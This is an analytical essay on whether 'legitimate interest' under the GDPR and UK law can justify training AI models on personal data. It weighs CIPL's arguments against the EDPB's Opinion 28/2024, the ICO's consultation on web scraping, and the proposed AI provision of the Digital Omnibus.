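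Developers have a better argument for refusing an objection after training, when honouring it could mean retraining the model at great expense. The EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. But developers know this before they start and can let people object earlier. The EDPB suggests an unconditional opt-out before processing begins and a waiting period between collecting the data and using them. CIPL mentions opt-outs only as something that older data or less transparent uses may need. If it recommended them more widely, its claim that the right to object is a meaningful safeguard would be much stronger.

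### Sensitive data

CIPL concedes that legitimate interest alone is not enough for sensitive data, and wants the law changed. It made the wider case for reform in *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025), objecting that the law often restricts such data even when developers need them to detect bias. For example, a company cannot easily check whether a recruitment tool disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing which applicants belong to it. In December 2025, the EU's AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for this purpose under strict safeguards, but CIPL pointed out that developers of other systems had no such permission. It cites the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's November 2025 package of changes to EU digital law, as a step towards closing this gap.

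CIPL gives the example of a therapy chatbot, which must recognise signs of suicidal thoughts. Its developer may therefore need to train it on conversations about users' mental health. Safety is a strong interest, but it does not satisfy Article 9. CIPL says the developer must also meet a further condition, but does not say which. Explicit consent is the obvious candidate, since the developer could request it from its own users. Despite CIPL's objections to consent, it is therefore hard to avoid in some of the cases where the data are most private.

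Developers who scrape the web do not have that option, but the EDPB now sees a narrow alternative, based on *GC and Others*, a 2019 CJEU judgment about search engines. It may apply where a developer collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite filtering, and its activity sufficiently resembles a search engine's. The developer must also delete such data as soon as it finds them and prevent the model from revealing them. This could help a developer who accidentally collects someone's medical history, but not one who wants to train on medical histories.

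## How regulators and EU lawmakers have answered

By the time CIPL published its paper in December 2025, EU and UK regulators had accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for AI training, but had set conditions that many developers will find hard to meet. EU lawmakers are now negotiating a change to the GDPR that would expressly mention AI, and they disagree about how permissive it should be.

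### The Irish request and CIPL's case study

The data protection authority of Ireland, where many large technology companies have their EU headquarters, requested Opinion 28/2024 from the EDPB on 4 September 2024. It said that national authorities had no common position on AI models and asked four questions. Two were about how a controller can show that legitimate interest is an appropriate legal basis, both for training a model on first-party and third-party data and for using the finished model. The other two were whether a trained model can still contain personal data and what the consequences are if the training was unlawful.

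The EDPB (2024) heard from companies, industry associations, NGOs, law firms and academics on 5 November and adopted the Opinion on 17 December. CIPL gave its views in a parallel consultation on the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), the draft general guidance on legitimate interest. CIPL appears in the list of responses as an "academic/research institution", a description that omits its corporate funding.

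In its response of 20 November, CIPL offered a case study on AI training. It listed benefits such as better access to information, less biased models and products that work in local languages, so that Europeans would gain as much from AI as other people. It argued that people can reasonably expect companies to improve their products by developing models. If companies used the data only to train, run and improve the model, and people could object at any time, CIPL thought the effect on their privacy would be "minimal". It did not say how it reached that estimate, and the case study does not test whether the training needs personal data at all.

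CIPL also compared developers with search engines, citing a 2013 opinion in which an Advocate General accepted legitimate interest as a basis for web search. The comparison is reasonable for the purpose test, since both services help people find information. But in its 2014 judgment in the same case, the CJEU held that people can require a search engine to remove certain results about them. A search engine can delist a page fairly easily, but a developer may have to retrain a model to remove what it learned from that page.

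### Where the EDPB and CIPL agree

The EDPB agreed with CIPL that no legal basis ranks above another and that legitimate interest can support AI training. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, welcomed the EDPB's Opinion in *EDPB Opinion on AI Data Processing* (2024), saying it means that developers can properly train models on personal data. That claim is too strong, because the EDPB left the outcome to national authorities, which must examine each case.

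CIPL also overstates how far regulators agree with it. In its December 2025 paper, CIPL wrote that regulators "such as the EDPB and the ICO" had acknowledged that legitimate interest may be the "sole legal basis" for some training, for example on scraped data. The footnote cites only the ICO, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. Ireland had asked the EDPB how a controller relying on legitimate interest should justify it, and the EDPB answered without ruling out the other five bases. The EDPB moved closer to CIPL's claim only in 2026, when it published draft guidelines on web scraping that treat consent as unlikely to work.

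### What the EDPB requires at each test

The EDPB gives three examples of interests that may pass the purpose test: developing a chatbot to assist users, detecting fraud, and improving the detection of threats to an information system. CIPL, which had asked for more positive examples, repeated all three in its 2025 paper. The examples are only modestly encouraging, because the purpose test is the easiest of the three tests a project must pass.

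At the necessity stage, the EDPB tells authorities to look closely at how much personal data the developer plans to use. The result may also depend on whether the developer has a direct relationship with the people concerned, a point on which the EDPB refers to the Dutch tennis case. Measures that make people harder to identify can help a developer pass this stage, even if they don't fully anonymise the data. This supports CIPL's emphasis on privacy-enhancing technologies.

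CIPL and the EDPB differ more on data minimisation. CIPL argues that the principle allows an amount of data appropriate to a model's benefits and risks, and says that the EDPB emphasised this. In the passage CIPL cites, the EDPB accepts that a developer may use personal data to avoid bias and errors, but only if the developer has clearly included this aim in its stated purpose and cannot achieve it with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. A developer who reads only CIPL's summary might think that a large expected benefit justifies a large dataset, whereas the EDPB would first ask what each part of the dataset contributes.

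The balancing test takes up most of the EDPB's analysis. The EDPB's concerns include models that reveal their training data and scraping without people's knowledge or against their wishes. It adds that collection on this scale may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. It also distinguishes the people in the training data from the people who later use the model. Someone who wrote an old forum post may never use the chatbot trained on it, so a developer cannot assume that the benefits to users make up for the risks to that person.

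The EDPB warns that using financial or location data may have a serious impact on people, although neither is sensitive data under Article 9. A month earlier, CIPL had asked the EDPB to drop or justify the idea that some ordinary data are "more private" than others, because the GDPR contains no such category. CIPL is right about the categories, but the balancing test is about consequences, and some ordinary data, such as a record of someone's movements, can plainly do more harm than others if leaked.

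CIPL and the EDPB disagree most sharply about reasonable expectations. The EDPB considers whether the data were public, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether people know that their data are online. In November 2024 CIPL objected to the EDPB's view that giving people the legally required information is not enough to make them expect the processing. CIPL argued that people form their expectations from this information. The EDPB repeated its view in the Opinion.

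A year later, CIPL nevertheless cited the Opinion to support its own view of notices. The paragraph it cites says only that authorities should consider the steps taken to inform people, and CIPL leaves out the warning two paragraphs earlier that notices are not sufficient. The EDPB's position is also more realistic, because few people read privacy notices.

The case law is not encouraging for CIPL either. The EDPB recalls that in the Meta case the CJEU did not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest. But the Court found it "doubtful" that this interest could override those of users who could not reasonably expect such extensive processing, particularly children. In its case study, CIPL assumes that people expect companies to develop models with their data. A company would need evidence for that assumption, such as a survey of its users.

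### Which safeguards count

If people's interests seem to outweigh the developer's, the developer can add mitigating measures to restore the balance. The EDPB insists that these must go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Besides the opt-out before training and the waiting period described earlier, its examples include:

- erasing people's data on request even where the GDPR gives them no right to erasure;
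- letting people report that a model has reproduced their personal data, so that the developer can try to remove them;
- excluding websites that refuse scraping, for instance through a robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid;
- excluding sources on particularly intrusive subjects, or content that could expose people to abuse;
- keeping a list that people can join to have their data on certain sites left out of the collection.

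CIPL's list of safeguards mixes extra measures with existing legal duties. It includes differential privacy and output filters, which the EDPB also recognises, but also transparency, data security, storage limits and the right to object, all of which the GDPR already requires. CIPL describes data minimisation as a "key safeguard" in the balancing test, although a controller must minimise data whatever its legal basis. A company that followed this list could believe it had passed the balancing test when it had only complied with the law. CIPL's 2024 case study was better in this respect, because it proposed an opt-out that people could use at any time and apparently without giving reasons.

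The draft guidelines had also called for controllers to repeat the balancing test after adding safeguards. CIPL objected that this would produce two sets of paperwork, and proposed assessing the safeguards within a single test. The procedural objection is fair, as long as the single document shows how serious the risks were before the safeguards and how much each safeguard reduces them.

Since at least 2021, CIPL has resisted having companies publish their balancing tests. The EDPB does not require publication, but it tells authorities to consider whether a company has published its test, because publication may increase transparency and fairness. This seems a sensible compromise. A company can keep its test private, but publishing it lets outsiders look for mistakes and gives the regulator a reason to trust the company.

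### When the training was unlawful

A developer that gets the assessment wrong may have trained its model without a legal basis. The EDPB says authorities can then impose a fine, restrict the processing or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, as long as the order is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

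If personal data remain in the model, the unlawful training may also affect its later use. The developer must consider the unlawful training in any new legitimate interest assessment. Another company that deploys the model should check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement.

Unlawful training has milder consequences if the developer can show that the model is anonymous, meaning that the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training should not prevent its use. Authorities can still punish the training, but the developer could keep a valuable product that it built unlawfully. Whether this happens depends largely on how strictly authorities examine claims of anonymity. The EDPB expects thorough testing, including attempts to extract training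 data.

### The UK consultation

The UK kept the three tests of legitimate interest when it left the EU. In January 2024 the ICO asked for evidence on whether legitimate interest could justify scraping the web to train generative AI. CIPL (2024) responded on 1 March. It later cited this response when it wrote that legitimate interest "may be the only reasonably available legal basis" for algorithmic training.

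The ICO's conclusions in *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models* support CIPL on this point. The ICO found that legitimate interest is the only available legal basis for training on scraped data under current practices. It rejected consent partly because people could not have foreseen this use when they put their data online, and because they would struggle to withdraw consent if removing their data meant retraining the model.

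Both reasons also count against legitimate interest. If people could not foresee the training, it was hardly within their reasonable expectations, and if developers cannot easily remove data, a later objection achieves little. The ICO found that only one legal basis is available, but developers must still meet the tests for that basis, and those who fail have no legal basis.

The consultation made the ICO more sceptical that scraping is necessary. It had initially thought that most generative AI training would need scraped data, and AI developers agreed, citing the amount and variety of text they require. Respondents from the creative industries disagreed, pointing out that developers can license data from publishers. The ICO also received evidence that some publishers collect personal data directly from people and license it openly. The ICO now expects developers to explain why they cannot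 use another source. This puts the burden of proof on developers, though it does not prove that licensed data would be enough for a large language model.

Many civil society respondents argued that people's rights would usually prevail in the balancing test, because people lose control of their data and cannot tell how the processing affects them. Developers replied that innovation benefits society. The ICO did not accept that innovation is automatically beneficial and asked for evidence of the benefits. It also wants developers to consider financial harm, such as a fashion model losing work to a digital copy of herself.

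The ICO calls scraping for AI "invisible processing" and found that many developers were not meeting their basic duty to inform people. Respondents suggested many technical safeguards but gave the ICO too little verifiable evidence to judge whether they work. CIPL acknowledges that regulators set a high threshold and often find notices inadequate. It recommends many of the same kinds of safeguards but does not supply the missing evidence, which its member companies are well placed to provide.

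The UK has since created a separate legal basis called "recognised legitimate interests", which CIPL highlighted in its 2025 paper. It covers listed purposes, such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, without requiring a balancing test. AI training is not on the list. Adding it would give developers much more certainty, but would remove the part of the assessment that considers the people whose data is used. In September 2026, CIPL responded to a UK government consultation on data regulation and AI.

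### The proposed change to the GDPR

The European Commission took a less drastic approach in the Digital Omnibus. It proposed a new Article 88c, under which companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI where the processing is necessary and people's interests do not override it. The proposal included an unconditional right to object, which would have improved on the current rule that individuals must give reasons.

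The Commission also made an exception for cases where other EU or national law expressly requires consent. National parliaments could use this to protect their citizens better. But a developer training one model on data from several countries might then face different rules in each, which would undermine the legal certainty the change is meant to provide.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and renumbered the provision as Article 88bis. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) summarises it as allowing companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), without asking for consent. Cornelißen adds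 that many developers already do this, but that its legality has been disputed.

Critics called the plan a "blanket permission" for AI training before the vote, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The strongest criticism came from noyb, the privacy organisation led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. Its statement *AI* (2026) describes the change as "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' profits would generally prevail over people's rights. The permission would cover people who have never been an AI company's customers, and chats and posts from decades ago. noyb also expects large American companies to gain most, because few European firms have as much data or capital.

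noyb is right that the Council's safeguards add little. The new article refers to the right to object in Article 21 and to the general duty in Article 24 to take appropriate measures, both of which apply already. If these references are all that remains of the Commission's safeguards, as noyb suggests, people would lose the unconditional right to object. That would be a serious loss, because it was the part of the proposal that best answered the criticism that individuals have little control under legitimate interest.

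noyb's claim that processing for AI would become automatically lawful is less certain, because a provision that refers to Article 6(1)(f) would ordinarily still require the necessity and balancing tests. Developers would probably argue that lawmakers must have meant to change something, and that courts should therefore give more weight to AI development in the balance, but courts might not agree.

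The case for legal certainty has a similar weakness. The CJEU already accepts that commercial interests can be legitimate, and the EDPB accepts that developing an AI service may be a legitimate interest. If Article 88bis only confirms this, it settles a question that was hardly open and leaves the harder questions of necessity and reasonable expectations unresolved. It would make the law much more predictable only if it also relaxed those two tests, and noyb objects to relaxing them. Lawmakers could provide certainty with less risk by specifying which safeguards a developer must adopt, starting with an unconditional opt-out.

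The Council did decline to loosen the GDPR's definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that it would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. A looser definition could have taken more training outside the GDPR, because using data that are not personal requires no legal basis. CIPL's 2025 paper cites the CJEU's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, under which pseudonymised data may fall outside the definition for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. CIPL acknowledges that this is a high threshold.

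In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) nevertheless described the Council's overall position as protecting trade secrets while weakening data protection. The text is not yet law. In early October the political groups in the European Parliament still disagreed widely, and Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027. It must then negotiate a final text with the Council, with the Commission also taking part. Until a new law takes effect, developers who rely on legitimate interest must pass the existing three tests.
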